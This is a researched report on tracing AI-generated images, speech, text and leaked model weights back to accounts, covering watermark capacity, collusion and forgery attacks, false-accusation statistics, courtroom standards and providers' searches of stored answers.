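In *We Can Hide More Bits*, Petrov, Fernandez and colleagues (2025) present Chunky Seal, a watermark that hides 1,024 bits in an image, with image quality and robustness similar to its 256-bit predecessor's. They argue that the limit is far higher. They hid 456,509 bits in a plain grey image when the mark did not have to survive any editing.

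In *High-Capacity Robust Watermarking Technology for High-Resolution Images*, Wu, Qian and colleagues (2026) fit 32,768 bits into a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels by dividing it into blocks and giving each block its own short watermark. This leaves 32 pixels for each bit, compared with 4,096 if the same picture carried 256 bits. *What Limits Robustness in Deep Image Watermarking* (2026) describes the same trade-off in watermarks that lay their bits out as a grid, where a longer payload leaves a smaller patch of the picture for each bit.

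A provider that expects no collusion needs only about 30 bits for an account number and can use the rest for error correction. Resisting just two colluders among a million users takes about 2,700 bits even with the shorter version of Tardos's code, which is more than Chunky Seal can hold. A payload of 32,768 bits would be long enough to resist seven colluders if the software could read nearly all of it.

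### A user's identity in synthetic speech

*Learning to Watermark Speech Synthesis Against Model-Driven Reconstruction* (Weizhi Liu, Yue Li and colleagues, 2026) describes THRIVE, a system that puts a 16-bit user identity into speech while a text-to-speech model generates it. THRIVE adjusts the model's internal numbers at several stages of generation. Two decoders then look for the mark, one in the sound wave and one in the spectrum, which shows how strong each frequency is over time. For each bit, the software uses whichever decoder seems more reliable.

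Converting the speech to MP3 or to Opus, a format common in internet calls, left 99.9% of the bits readable. After ordinary processing such as compression, filtering and added noise, THRIVE's closest match among 10,000 users was the right person 93.2% of the time with one speech model and 95.3% with another.

These figures fell to 39.4% and 26.6% when other AI models had rebuilt the sound, as neural audio compressors and some noise-removal tools do. With only 16 bits, even one error can make it hard to identify the right user. If a provider assigned 10,000 of the 65,536 possible strings at random, a single misread bit would make at least one innocent user match at least as well as the real one about 93% of the time.

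### What happens when users average their copies?

If two people have the same recording with different marks, they can line up their copies and average them sample by sample. The speech stays the same because both copies contain it, but each mark drops to half its strength. The marks still reinforce each other where the two payloads have the same bit, but they roughly cancel out where the bits differ, and there the decoder's answer may be little better than chance.

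Yangming Liu, Haiyun Li and colleagues (2026), in *Averaging Collusion Breaks Traceability in Personalized Neural Audio Watermarking*, tested this on five audio watermarks, using 300 ten-second recordings. The software read every copy correctly before mixing. After averaging two copies, it read a payload that belonged to neither user in 87.7% to 99.7% of trials, with little loss of sound quality. The colluders didn't need to know how the watermarks worked or align the copies perfectly. With five copies, the average failure rate stayed above 96.5% even when one was shifted by up to 50 milliseconds.

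Replacing the payloads with a fingerprinting code might not solve the problem. Such codes rely on the marking assumption, under which colluders can't change a bit that is the same in all their copies. Yangming Liu and colleagues tested this with pairs of payloads that differed in only one bit. One watermark, AudioSeal, nearly always returned one of the two payloads. Another, VoiceMark, often returned a third when the mix was close to even, so blending must have changed bits that were the same in both copies. A code's guarantee would not hold for such a watermark.

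Colluders can also try to frame an innocent user. If they know their own payloads and the victim's, they can give some copies more weight than others. With eight copies, this produced the victim's payload in 92.3% of attempts on the most predictable of the five watermarks, but in about 1% on VoiceMark and one other.

A provider can protect innocent users by refusing to name anyone when the decoder's confidence in the bits is low. Such a check rejected all blends of eight evenly averaged copies for three of the watermarks, and 77.7% and 88.0% of them for the other two, while accepting about 95% of genuine single copies. It also cut the success rate of the steering attack to 4.4% or less, but it does not identify who made a rejected blend.

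### Giving each user a direction

Nurlanov, Weißberg and Bernard (2026), in *Beyond Bit Matching*, designed an image watermark that can identify the people behind a blend. Their system, VectorMark, gives each user a direction in a space of 1,024 dimensions instead of a string of bits to be read one by one. Ordinary space has room for only three directions at right angles to one another. In 1,024 dimensions, almost any two random directions are close to a right angle, so a million users can have directions that barely overlap. The system works as follows:

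1. The provider gives each user a list of 1,024 numbers, which describes an arrow of length 1.
2. A neural network turns the list into a faint pattern and adds it to the picture, mainly in textured areas where people are less likely to notice it.
3. A second network examines a suspect picture and estimates the direction of the arrow.
4. The software compares this direction with every user's. The score is the cosine of the angle between them, which is 1 for the same direction and 0 for a right angle. The software names every user whose score passes a threshold.

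If *K* colluders average their copies, the blended pattern points along the sum of their arrows. By Pythagoras' theorem, the sum of *K* arrows of length 1 at right angles to each other has length √*K*. Scaling that sum to length 1 gives each colluder a score of 1/√*K*, or about 0.32 for ten colluders.

An innocent user's score is typically within about 0.03 (1/√1,024) of zero. A threshold of 0.174 keeps the risk of naming any innocent person among a million users at 1%. Ten colluders scored 0.285 on average, somewhat below the ideal because the networks do not preserve directions perfectly.

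Nurlanov and colleagues tested this on 2,000 pictures with three randomly generated lists of users. The table shows the results for a million users.

| Colluders | Share of colluders found | Found every colluder | Found every colluder and nobody else | Named an innocent user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 99.0% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.0% | 1.1% |
| 15 | 93.6% | 52.5% | 52.1% | 1.1% |
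| 20 | 68.5% | 0.7% | 0.7% | 0.9% |

Even with 20 colluders, the software found about 14 on average. The false accusation rate stayed near 1% throughout because it depends on the threshold, not the number of colluders.

The researchers' extrapolation implies that a stricter threshold could reduce this risk to about three in a million and still catch all ten colluders around 90% of the time. This estimate assumes that innocent users' scores follow the theoretical distribution even at extremes too rare to test, and the researchers warn that their checks do not establish this.

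### Is a direction better than a string of bits?

Ordinary bit-string watermarks did much worse in the same experiments, partly because they were short. None with 30 to 100 bits ever identified all five members of a group. Chunky Seal, which has 1,024 bits, did much better. In a separate test with a million users, it identified exactly the right colluders 92.3% of the time when there were five, but only 0.2% of the time when there were ten.

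Some of the remaining gap came from rounding. A decoder normally rounds each bit to 0 or 1 and discards its confidence in that value. When the researchers kept Chunky Seal's confidence in each bit, its result for ten colluders rose from 0.2% to 44.1%. VectorMark scored 97.4% in this test, and 62.4% when its numbers were rounded to bits. However, Chunky Seal's mark is fainter than VectorMark's, and identifying the whole group is harder than what a fingerprinting code guarantees.

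In theory, the number of dimensions VectorMark needs grows in proportion to the number of colluders, while the length of Tardos's code grows with the square of that number. For ten colluders (*K*), a million users (*N*) and a 1% risk of false accusation (δ), the idealised formula 2*K* ln(*N*/δ) gives about 370 dimensions. The shorter version of Tardos's code needs about 44,000 bits.

VectorMark achieves this saving by assuming that the colluders average their copies, whereas Tardos's proof covers any attack that obeys the marking assumption. Laarhoven found a similar saving for codes designed only against majority voting. Colluders who know how VectorMark works can do better than averaging by estimating the marks from the differences between their copies, then subtracting part of that estimate from the blend. A mild version of this attack reduced exact identification of ten colluders from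 97.9% to 70.4%. A stronger version reduced it to 8.3% but damaged the picture more.

### When do users have copies of the same picture?

Averaging works only if the copies match apart from their marks. Two people who give an image generator the same prompt normally get different pictures, and averaging them produces something like a double exposure. They could cut and paste parts of the two pictures instead, but each part would still carry the mark of the picture it came from.

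Matching copies are common when someone distributes a finished work, such as a stock photograph or an unreleased film. VectorMark is intended for such cases, in which an owner gives each recipient a marked copy and later investigates a leak. An AI service could create the same situation if it let users fix the random seed, the number from which the generator derives its random choices. Two accounts could then request the same underlying picture and receive it with different marks. Matching copies would also be easy to get from a service that marks any file a user uploads, since one person could upload the same picture through several accounts.

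For most AI-generated pictures, an attacker would be more likely to edit a single copy than to average several. A developer that sends the same model to many customers has more reason to worry about averaging.

### Marking each licensee's copy of a model

A developer that licenses a model for use on customers' own computers has to give them the model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Any customer can then leak the weights. Meta released its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, but within days the weights were on the file-sharing network BitTorrent.

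*Plug-and-Play Multi-Licensee Robust Watermarking for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs* (Liu, Shin and Wang, 2026) presents PPMoE, a way to mark each copy of a model without retraining the model for every licensee. PPMoE is for mixture-of-experts models, which contain many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them.

In the default version, each licensee has a code of 16 symbols, and each symbol can take four values. The developer trains 64 small sets of weight changes, called adapters, one for each value at each position. When the prompt contains a secret trigger, such as an unusual string of punctuation, an adapter makes the router choose a particular expert. Otherwise, the adapter has almost no effect. To make a licensee's copy, the developer adds the 16 adapters for that licensee's code to the model's weights.

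If a copy leaks, the developer can enter the triggers and see which experts the router selects. It can also subtract the original weights from the leaked ones and find which adapters make up the difference. In tests on five models, both methods read every symbol correctly and always identified the right licensee out of 10,000. The marked models kept 96.9% of the originals' accuracy on four sets of tasks, although one model's score on mathematics problems fell from 67.4% to 62.7%.

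The developer can also test a copy that it can reach only through an online service, by sending prompts that contain the triggers and checking which combination of adapters best explains the answers. With 128 queries per copy, this method recovered 234 of 240 complete codes from the text of the answers alone.

This method requires access to the suspect service. A romance scam victim has only the messages that the scammer's bot wrote in response to ordinary prompts, and the triggers can't help trace those. But if investigators find the bot while it is still running, they may be able to send it the triggers and learn whose copy it uses.

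### What if licensees merge their copies?

Licensees can collude by averaging the weights of their copies, just as others average images. The merged model still works, and each adapter remains in it at reduced strength. If three of five colluders have the same symbol at some position, the merged model contains the adapter for that symbol at 60% strength.

This gives the developer more information than a spliced film gives a distributor, because it shows how many colluders had each symbol. At each position, five copies can divide among four symbols in 56 ways, so 16 positions allow up to 56¹⁶, or about 2⁹³, patterns. There are only about 2⁶⁰ ways to choose five licensees from 10,000, so a short code can be enough to identify the group.

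The table shows the largest group in which Liu, Shin and Wang identified every colluder in every trial. The results were the same for all five models.

| Code | Adapters to train | 100 licensees | 1,000 licensees | 10,000 licensees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 symbols, 4 values each | 64 | 20 | 8 | 5 |
| 32 symbols, 4 values each | 128 | 64 | 16 | 8 |
| 12 symbols, 16 values each | 192 | 64 | 50 | 20 |

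If several groups fit the evidence equally well, the developer names nobody.

PPMoE draws its codes at random in the same way as Tardos, but its codes are much too short for Tardos's guarantee. Each has sixteen symbols with four possible values, or 32 bits, while even the shorter version of Tardos's code needs about 8,000 bits for five colluders, 10,000 users and a 1% risk of false accusation. PPMoE's good results depend on measuring how strongly each adapter appears in the merged weights. In the experiment, the colluders' copies were averaged and the developer had the merged file. Colluders might instead take some layers from one copy and some from another, which would hide how many of them had each symbol. Identifying them through an online service would also be harder, because the developer would see only the merged model's answers.

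A licensee acting alone may also change the model, for instance by training it further on its own data. After 300 steps of such training, the developer could still read at least 98% of the symbols from the router's choices. Removing the least-used half of the experts in the marked layers reduced that share to between 33% and 59%, but the developer could still recover the full code by comparing the weights.

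### Can outputs reveal a copy that has no mark?

An investigator cannot distinguish identical copies of a model by their text, however much of it is available. Copies that differ slightly, such as two versions of a model, do leave evidence, and an investigator who can run both can calculate which was more likely to have produced the text.

PPMoE's copies suggest roughly how much text this takes, because their answers to ordinary prompts also differ slightly from the original model's. For Alibaba's Qwen3, the difference averaged 0.041 nats per token on one set of prompts. At that rate, about 340 tokens written by the original model would typically be a million times more probable under the original than under the marked copy. The investigator would need to know the prompt, because changing the prompt can affect the probabilities far more than slightly changing the weights.

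Access to the suspect service makes the comparison easier, because the investigator can choose prompts on which the candidates differ most. Liu, Shin and Wang used their triggers this way to check whether a model was marked at all, and the test correctly classified every marked copy and every unmarked original. A match identifies a version of a model, but it can't distinguish between two companies that run the same version or two accounts that use the same copy.

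### Running the model again

A provider that has logged a request's prompt, settings and random seed can check whether that request produced a particular text by running the same model with them again. The second run should give the same output as the first.

Small rounding differences between chips can change which word the model picks when the choice is close, and every word after that may then be different too. The provider can avoid this problem by checking one word at a time. It gives the model the suspect text up to some point, calculates the probabilities for the next word, and checks whether the logged random number would have picked the word that follows in the text. A rounding difference then causes one mismatch without affecting the rest of the comparison.

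The logged seed plays the same role as a user's secret list of random numbers in Li and colleagues' watermark, so a match needs about as much text. With the same entropy and risk of error as in the earlier example, identifying one request among a billion would again take about 69 unedited tokens. It would also require running the model on a billion logged prompts, so the method is better suited to checking a few suspected requests.

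Rerunning the model doesn't help trace a text if the output was predictable. The prompt "repeat this text", followed by the text, will reproduce almost anything with any seed. Many services also let customers turn off randomness, so that the model always picks the most likely word. Two accounts that send the same prompt with this setting should get the same answer, and rerunning the model can't show which of them published it. It also can't show where a text came from if someone else has the same weights, prompt and seed, which may happen with a model that anyone can download.

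## What if the mark is removed, forged or points to the wrong person?

Most of the recovery rates in the previous sections are for outputs that nobody had tried to disguise. A scammer who expects an investigation can have a second model reword every message to remove the mark. A forger can copy the mark from an innocent person's picture onto a harmful one. Even a correct match identifies only an account, and the account holder may have done nothing wrong.

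### Can any watermark resist removal?

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, define a strong watermark as one that an attacker with limited computing power can't remove without making the output noticeably worse. They prove that no such watermark can exist if two assumptions hold:

1. The attacker can judge whether a changed output is still as good a response to the prompt as the original.
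2. The attacker can make small random changes, enough of which preserve the quality, and a long series of such changes can lead from any good response to any other.

An attacker can repeatedly make random changes to a watermarked text, keeping only those that preserve its quality. After enough changes, the result no longer depends on the starting text, just as the order of a well-shuffled pack of cards no longer depends on its original order. The result is therefore also unrelated to the secret key, so a detector that rarely flags unmarked text will rarely flag it. The proof doesn't rely on how the watermark works, so a cleverer design or a better-guarded key wouldn't prevent the attack.

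The new text has to be as good as the original, but it can have a different meaning. A student who wants to hide the use of AI needs only another essay that would get the same grade, and a romance scammer needs only another persuasive message. The second assumption fails if a prompt has only one right answer, but a watermark can't be embedded in that case either, because embedding one requires a choice between possible outputs.

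Zhang and colleagues tried this on three text watermarks. For the best known of them, the average p-value (the chance that unmarked text would look at least as marked) rose from 0.002 to 0.187, too high to count as evidence of a mark. GPT-4, used as a judge, preferred the originals only slightly. The approach also worked on two image watermarks.

Harel-Canada, Erol and colleagues (2025), in *Sandcastles in the Storm*, questioned both assumptions. They used software to make hundreds of changes to a text, then asked language models which of two starting texts it came from. The models, with stronger ones handling the hardest cases, answered correctly in all 4,555 tests, so the changed texts were still clearly traceable to their starting points. Automatic judges of quality also made many mistakes. The attacks removed the mark 26% of the time on average, but only about 10% of the time without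 making the text worse, according to human reviewers.

These results weaken the claim that removal is inevitable, but they don't show that removal is hard. A story can lose the word choices that carried the mark and still keep its plot, which makes it easy to match to the original. Better automatic judges would also help the attacker. As Harel-Canada and colleagues note, the argument only matters for attackers whose own model is much weaker than the watermarked one. Someone with an equally good model can use it to generate a fresh answer.

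Zhang and colleagues accept that weaker watermarks are still useful against people who make little effort to remove them. The Next Web's *Google’s SynthID watermark just debunked its first high-profile deepfake* describes such a case from 2026, a hoax image of US senator Mitch McConnell. The SynthID mark was still readable after people had taken screenshots of the picture and shared them on several platforms. It showed that the picture was AI-generated, but not who had made it.

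### How much editing does a mark survive?

Anthropic expects some of Claude's watermark to remain after light editing and none after a complete rewrite, but most editing falls between the two.

*Watermark under Fire* (2024) provides some of the most detailed measurements of how well text watermarks withstand editing. Tamim and Khan (2026), in *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness*, quote its results for SynthID-Text, the method that Anthropic adapted. Detection fell from 99.8% of unedited texts to 49.8% after moderate paraphrasing and 23.2% after translation. A single paraphrase by ChatGPT brought detection below 30% for every watermark in the study. The study now covers 12 watermarks and 12 kinds of attack.

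In newer tests, rewording also made watermarks harder to detect. *SAMark* (2026) reports a detection rate below 30% for SynthID after a model paraphrased whole paragraphs, with the detector set to flag 1% of unmarked texts. *WoE Wrote It?* (2026) tested a new watermark for mixture-of-experts models and detected it in 34.9% of paraphrased texts from one model and 57.0% from another. Rijo reported that detection of OpenAI's textGrain dropped to 17% after a quarter of the words were changed.

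In Tamim and Khan's own experiments, which had the most extreme result, paraphrasing removed the mark in 199 of 200 attempts on texts that the detectors had originally caught. But those attempts started from at most 20 different texts, and the detectors had missed 70% to 83% of the marked texts before any paraphrasing. Each text was also only 50 tokens long, a quarter of the length at which the EU's Code starts to require a mark, so the result is weak evidence about long documents.

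These figures are for detecting that a model was involved. Identifying an account takes more evidence, so editing defeats it sooner.

### One user with a second model

Traitor tracing relies on the marking assumption, which is that colluders cannot remove marks that all their copies share. Rewriting the text with a second model breaks this assumption because it can destroy those marks too. It requires only one account and a second model, which may run on the user's own computer, whereas collusion requires several accounts and careful mixing of the copies. Rewriting is therefore a bigger threat than collusion for text, and a longer fingerprinting code does not stop it.

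The result then depends on the scheme's design. Cohen and colleagues' scheme would find too many gaps and return no customer, but a scheme that reads a 0 or a 1 at every position, however weak the evidence, could return an innocent customer's number.

The second model may also leave its own mark. Anthropic says a translation by Claude carries Claude's watermark, because Claude chooses every word. A scammer who used Claude to reword another model's messages would therefore replace one provider's mark with another's. If the new mark identified accounts, it could still lead to the scammer.

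### Copying a mark onto something else

A forger can imitate a watermark without knowing its secret key. *On the Learnability of Watermarks for Language Models* (2023) describes a model that learned another model's watermark from samples of its text. In a test of harmful requests, the imitator gave harmful answers 71% of the time, while the original model gave none. The median p-value of those answers was 0.002, so a typical one looked more marked than all but about one in 500 unmarked texts. That could be enough to embarrass the original model's developer, but a provider that requires a p-value of one in a million or lower would reject it.

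Copying a mark works better with pictures. In *WMCopier*, Dong, Shuai and colleagues (2025) forged marks using only a collection of marked pictures, without knowing how the watermark worked or having access to its detector. Amazon's detector accepted 99% to 100% of their forgeries, mostly at its highest confidence level, compared with 28% to 42% for an earlier method. The researchers reported the problem to Amazon and worked with the company on possible defences. They found that forged marks withstood editing somewhat less well than genuine ones, but not by enough to tell the two apart reliably.

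Someone can also change the meaning of a watermarked text while keeping enough of the original wording for the mark to remain. *Defending LLM Watermarking Against Spoofing Attacks with Contrastive Representation Learning* (2025) gives the example of an attacker turning a text full of praise into harsh criticism. A watermark that survives more editing therefore also makes it easier for a forger to change the meaning without removing the mark.

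Forgery does more harm when the mark identifies a customer rather than only the provider. A provider wrongly blamed for a picture can run its own detector and search its own records, but a customer has neither. *Reject and Report* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that a single marked picture is enough to forge some of the most advanced image watermarks, which nobody can detect without the key. If such a mark carried an account number, a forger could frame a customer using one AI picture the customer had posted online.

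### Defences against forgery

One defence against forgery is to vary the mark so that forgers have no consistent pattern to copy. *Mitigating Watermark Forgery in Generative Models via Randomized Key Selection* (2025) proposes picking a key at random from a pool for each request, and Dong and colleagues suggest doing the same with the hidden message. This makes it harder to learn a mark from a large collection of pictures, but it doesn't stop someone from copying the mark from a single one.

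*Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) found that every method of forging text watermarks by learning from examples left statistical traces that the paper's tests could detect. Those tests might miss a genuine text that someone had altered by hand.

A third approach ties the mark to the content. Wang and colleagues do this for pictures with a system called Tripwire-WM. Many image generators start from random noise, which is a long list of positive and negative numbers. Existing undetectable watermarks hide the mark in the plus and minus signs. Tripwire-WM leaves the signs alone and uses the sizes of the numbers to store a coded summary of what the picture shows. It works as follows:

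1. The software chooses the signs so that they carry the watermark and a number for this particular picture.
2. It generates a draft from those signs and computes a summary of the draft's content.
3. It writes the summary into the sizes of the numbers and generates the final picture.
4. To check a suspect picture, the detector works backwards to the noise, reads the stored summary and compares it with what the picture shows. If the watermark is valid but the summary doesn't fit, the detector reports a forgery.

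In tests on a standard set of image descriptions, the new defence accepted no forgeries made by transferring a mark onto an existing picture, while the best earlier defence accepted up to 55.0%. When the attacker generated a new picture from the copied noise, the new defence accepted at most 1.8%, compared with up to 46.2% for the best earlier one. It still accepted at least 99% of genuine marked pictures, at a false-positive rate of one in a million. Each report also gives the number of the picture from which the forger took the mark, so the provider can find out whose work the forger misused.

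The method that computes the summary has to stay secret, and no mathematical proof guarantees that attackers can't work it out. Wang and colleagues also assume that forgers can't submit pictures to the detector, so a provider that offers a public checker, as OpenAI does for images, could not rely on their results.

A provider can also check a mark against its own records. If the mark contains the number of a single request, as Microsoft's does in Paint, and the provider still has the prompt, the provider can see whether the prompt fits the picture. If a harmful picture carries the number of a request for a birthday card, the mark is probably forged.

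### Matching one text against a billion accounts

Even if nobody has removed or forged a mark, a test can match innocent accounts. If the chance of matching an innocent account is one in a million, a search of a billion accounts will produce about 1,000 false matches. Even if the real source always matches, each of the roughly 1,001 matching accounts has only about a 0.1% chance of being the source.

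To say instead that each matching account is a million to one to be guilty is a well-known mistake called the prosecutor's fallacy. It confuses the chance that an innocent account would match with the chance that a matching account is innocent. The correct calculation multiplies the odds before the test by the strength of the evidence:

odds after the match = odds before the match × (chance that the real source matches ÷ chance that an innocent account matches)

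If a billion accounts are equally likely to be the source, the odds for each one start at about 1 to a billion. A match multiplies an account's odds by a million, to about 1 to 1,000. The table shows how these odds change if other evidence has narrowed the list first. Its figures apply when the source is on the list and always matches.

| Accounts on the list | Innocent matches expected | Chance that a matching account is the source |
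|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 1 million | 1 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 10 | 0.00001 | 99.999% |

A short list of suspects helps even if the culprit may not be on it. Suppose police have ten suspects but believe there is only a 1% chance that the culprit is among them. Each suspect then starts with a one in 1,000 chance of being the culprit, and a match raises this to about 99.9%.

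Investigators can also check the other evidence after the match. If payment records fit only one innocent account in 10,000, checking them would reduce the 1,000 innocent matches to about 0.1 on average. This works only if the payment records are independent of the watermark. An investigator who starts with a match and then looks for anything suspicious about that customer will often find something.

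Li and colleagues' δ/*N* threshold avoids the problem in another way, by requiring stronger evidence as the number of accounts (*N*) grows. But it limits the risk of a false accusation for only one text at a time. A provider that traced 10,000 texts a year, with a one-in-a-million risk each time, would have about a 1% chance of accusing an innocent customer that year. Zhang and colleagues give a similar warning about professors who run hundreds or thousands of essays through a detector.

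Nobody has shown in practice that a text watermark achieves an error rate as low as one in a million. *WoE Wrote It?* reports that its detector flagged at most 1.1% of paraphrased innocent texts. Tamim and Khan's version of SynthID flagged 10 of 184 paraphrased texts by people (5.4%), including a standard typing-test sentence. Their detector's threshold was only slightly above the average score for unmarked text, and short texts often reach that by chance. A stricter threshold would help, but a provider would need to test about three million unmarked texts without an error to confirm a one-in-a-million rate directly.

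### From the account to the person

Once chance matches are rare enough, other errors matter more. If one match in 1,000 results from a stolen account, the figure in the last row of the table should be no higher than about 99.9%. A correct match can also point to the wrong person in several ordinary situations.

The mark may lead to someone who generated the text but didn't misuse it. For example, a novelist might ask a chatbot for a convincing scam letter and publish it in a book. If a scammer copies the letter, the mark still leads to the novelist's account. Anthropic also warns that people may take excerpts from marked content or combine it with other material, so the marked part of a harmful document may be harmless. An investigator therefore needs to know which passage matched.

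A mark can point to the wrong person if the model only translated or edited somebody else's words. Suppose the victim of a romance scam uses Claude to translate the scammer's messages and gives the police the translations. If Claude's watermark identified accounts, it would lead to the victim rather than the scammer. Proofreading is less likely to cause this because it leaves little of a mark. But Anthropic says its watermark can't distinguish text that Claude wrote from text that it heavily edited.

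Tamim and Khan point out that a model trained on marked text can inherit the watermark without anyone intending to forge it. If a company used its account to generate training data and then released a model trained on it, text from that model might be traced to the company, no matter who wrote the prompts.

Several people may also share an account, as families and offices do. A thief may have taken it over, or it may belong to a business whose customers write the prompts, as the Telegram bot's account does.

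A culprit can also claim any of these explanations, so an investigator would check them against login times, payments, devices and what the account asked the model to do. For example, the requests could help show whether the user wanted a letter translated or invented.

### What would a match be worth in court?

Anthropic describes a detected mark as "not fully conclusive" evidence that Claude processed the content. A mark that identified an account could support the more specific claim that the account probably received a substantial part of the text from the model. That would be a good reason to preserve the account's records before the provider deletes them, and perhaps to ask a court for access. It would not establish who was using the account, what they had asked for or whether they meant harm. Monash Lens' *It’s not cheating, it’s quiet efficiency* makes the same point about students,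 whose use of AI may be legitimate, and adds that text without a mark may still come from AI.

Courts have no established standard for this kind of evidence. US federal judges assess scientific evidence using the criteria from *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals*, a 1993 Supreme Court case. They ask whether anyone can test the method, whether other scientists have reviewed it, how often it errs, whether standards govern its use and whether experts generally accept it. Tamim and Khan applied these criteria to three text watermarks. All three passed on testing and peer review but failed on error rates and standards. They passed only partly on acceptance, because researchers use watermarks but forensic laboratories do not. Some US states and many other countries apply different tests.

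Tamim and Khan imagine a trial in which a defence lawyer paraphrases the suspect text and shows that the mark has gone. This would damage the prosecution's case less than they suggest, because it would show only that the test can miss marked text. The original would still match, and the paraphrase offers no innocent explanation for that. Two more serious problems for a prosecutor are their finding that the detector sometimes flags human writing and the evidence that marks can be forged.

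Tamim and Khan also compare watermark tests with a digital forensics guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The guide divides the work into collecting, examining, analysing and reporting evidence, and they know of no watermark study that documents all four steps. For a scam message, this would mean keeping the original, recording every copy, setting the threshold before running the test and reporting the error rate for texts of that length. They draw a parallel with bite-mark and hair analysis, which courts accepted for decades without proper validation and which contributed to wrongful convictions.

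A defendant would also want an independent expert to repeat the test. For Claude's text, this would require Anthropic's cooperation, because Anthropic does not list defence lawyers among the groups eligible to use its detector. Anthropic could give the expert the key, but anyone who has the key to a SynthID-style watermark can also produce marked text. A court could instead appoint a laboratory to hold the key and run the test for both sides.

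## How do providers trace misuse through their own records, and what has it achieved?

A provider that saves its model's answers can search them for one similar in meaning to a suspect message, then look up the account that received it. The search doesn't need a watermark. Rewording a message can destroy its watermark but usually preserves its meaning, so the search can still find a match if the provider saved the original answer. Providers also monitor their own services for suspicious activity, and several of the best-documented investigations began that way.

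### Searching stored answers

In *Paraphrasing evades detectors of AI-generated text, but retrieval is an effective defense* (2023), Krishna, Song and colleagues proposed searching the provider's records to catch reworded text. The provider stores every answer its model gives. When someone submits a suspect text, the software finds the most similar stored answer and reports a match if the similarity passes a threshold.

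The researchers tried two ways to find the closest answer. One turns each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compares the lists. The other is BM25, an older search-engine method that looks for shared words and gives rare words more weight. After BM25 has found the best candidate, the software scores it as

2 × shared words ÷ (words in the suspect text + words in the stored answer).

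If a 100-word message shares 80 words with a 120-word answer, the score is 160/220, or 0.73. An unedited copy scores 1.

BM25 did better, even though it ignores meaning. To test it, Krishna and colleagues trained a paraphrasing model, DIPPER, to reword and reorder 300-token answers. They set the threshold so that 1% of human-written texts would match. The search detected 97.8% of the most heavily paraphrased answers from GPT-2, while a watermark detector detected 55.8%.

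That database held only 3,000 answers. The researchers then built two databases of 15 million machine-written texts each, one in the style of books and the other in the style of Wikipedia. The search found 97.3% of the paraphrased book passages and 80.4% of the Wikipedia ones, down from 98.3% and 90.0% with a million texts in each database. Short passages were much harder to find. In a database of 2 million texts, the search found fewer than a quarter of paraphrased 20-token passages, and accuracy began to level off only at about 50 tokens. Many chat messages are shorter than that, though an investigator could search for several consecutive messages together.

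Storage is a relatively small obstacle. Krishna and colleagues estimated in 2023 that ChatGPT produced about a trillion tokens a month, which would take up 5 terabytes, roughly the capacity of a portable hard disk. A laptop would take about 130 seconds to search a month's answers. ChatGPT has grown a great deal since then, but the data centres that run it have also grown.

A more determined attacker can paraphrase the text several times. The 2023 survey *Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* describes an experiment in which five rounds of paraphrasing cut the accuracy of such searches by 75%. It is unclear whether the text still meant the same thing by then, so the attacker may have evaded the search only by losing some of the original meaning.

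### From a matching text to an account

Krishna and colleagues measured detection rather than attribution, counting a paraphrase as caught if any stored text resembled it closely enough, even if that text was not its source. An investigator needs the source entry itself, because a similar one may belong to another customer. The risk of confusing entries grows with the archive, which will contain thousands of similar answers on popular topics. Krishna and colleagues expected longer answers to differ enough to tell apart, but pointed out that only a provider has an archive large enough to test this on billions of texts.

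Their 1% error rate would also be too high for naming customers, as with watermarks. An unedited copy is much stronger evidence. A 50-token message with 0.72 bits of entropy per token, as assumed earlier, contains 36 bits, so the chance that the model would give exactly the same answer to somebody else who sent the same prompt is about one in 69 billion. An exact match doesn't identify a single customer if the model has memorised the text. A search for the Gettysburg Address would find every account that had asked for it. Krishna and colleagues suggest that the provider also search the model's training data to recognise such passages.

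The records also contain dates, which a watermark normally does not. Suppose the victim of a romance scam pastes a suspicious message into a chatbot and asks for a corrected version. The provider's archive will contain nearly the same text under the victim's account, but the entry is later than the message, so the victim can't have been its source. It is also harder to frame someone using records than using a watermark. A forger can copy a watermark from a text that an innocent person has published, but can't add an entry to that person's records without getting into the account.

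Mixing answers from several accounts hinders a search of the provider's records less than it hinders a watermark. Each passage that is long enough can match its own record, so the search has no equivalent of a fingerprinting code's collusion bound. Krishna and colleagues reported promising early results on mixed texts. A scammer might instead request a long text in small pieces, each too short to find on its own. The provider can handle this by searching each prompt and answer together, because the prompt for each new piece normally contains the earlier ones.

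### What the archive may not contain

Providers can't search records they have deleted. Krishna and colleagues noted in 2023 that OpenAI kept conversations for at least 30 days to monitor abuse, even if the user had opted out. Retention terms have changed since. If a provider deleted everything after 30 days and a victim went to the police after three months, the victim might still have every message, while the provider would have only those from the last month. If a provider has agreed not to store a business customer's data, it can't search for the model's answers to that customer.

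The law enforcement policy that OpenAI (2025) published in December also requires investigators requesting records to specify a period and give enough information to "unambiguously identify the user account(s) at issue". This works for an investigator who already has a suspect's email address, but one who has only a scam message would first need OpenAI to find the account.

Other companies may stand between the provider and the user. A customer who gets Claude through Amazon, Google or Microsoft has an account with that cloud company, which may hold the name and payment details that an investigator needs. An unauthorised reseller is a bigger obstacle, because the provider sees the reseller's accounts and only the reseller knows who sent each request. Anthropic found that resellers often save their customers' conversations without their knowledge and sell them to AI companies as training data.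 A complete record may therefore exist, but whoever holds it has no intention of complying with a court order.

A customer may not know which model wrote the text. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group sold cheap access to Claude but secretly sent the requests to a different model. It also stole the buyers' real Claude logins. If one of those buyers was a scammer, investigators who found a receipt for the Claude access would have asked the wrong company for records.

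### Linking accounts to one operator

Matching a harmful output to an account identifies only that account, and a careful operator has many. Providers can sometimes tell from their records that two accounts belong to the same person, which they cannot tell from a watermark.

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes how the company connected about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to three Chinese AI companies: DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Distillation means training one model on another's answers. It is a common technique, but Anthropic doesn't allow competitors to use Claude for it and doesn't sell access to Claude in China. Several kinds of evidence linked the accounts:

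- **Payment and timing.** DeepSeek's accounts shared payment methods and sent identical patterns of traffic at coordinated times, apparently to spread the work among them.
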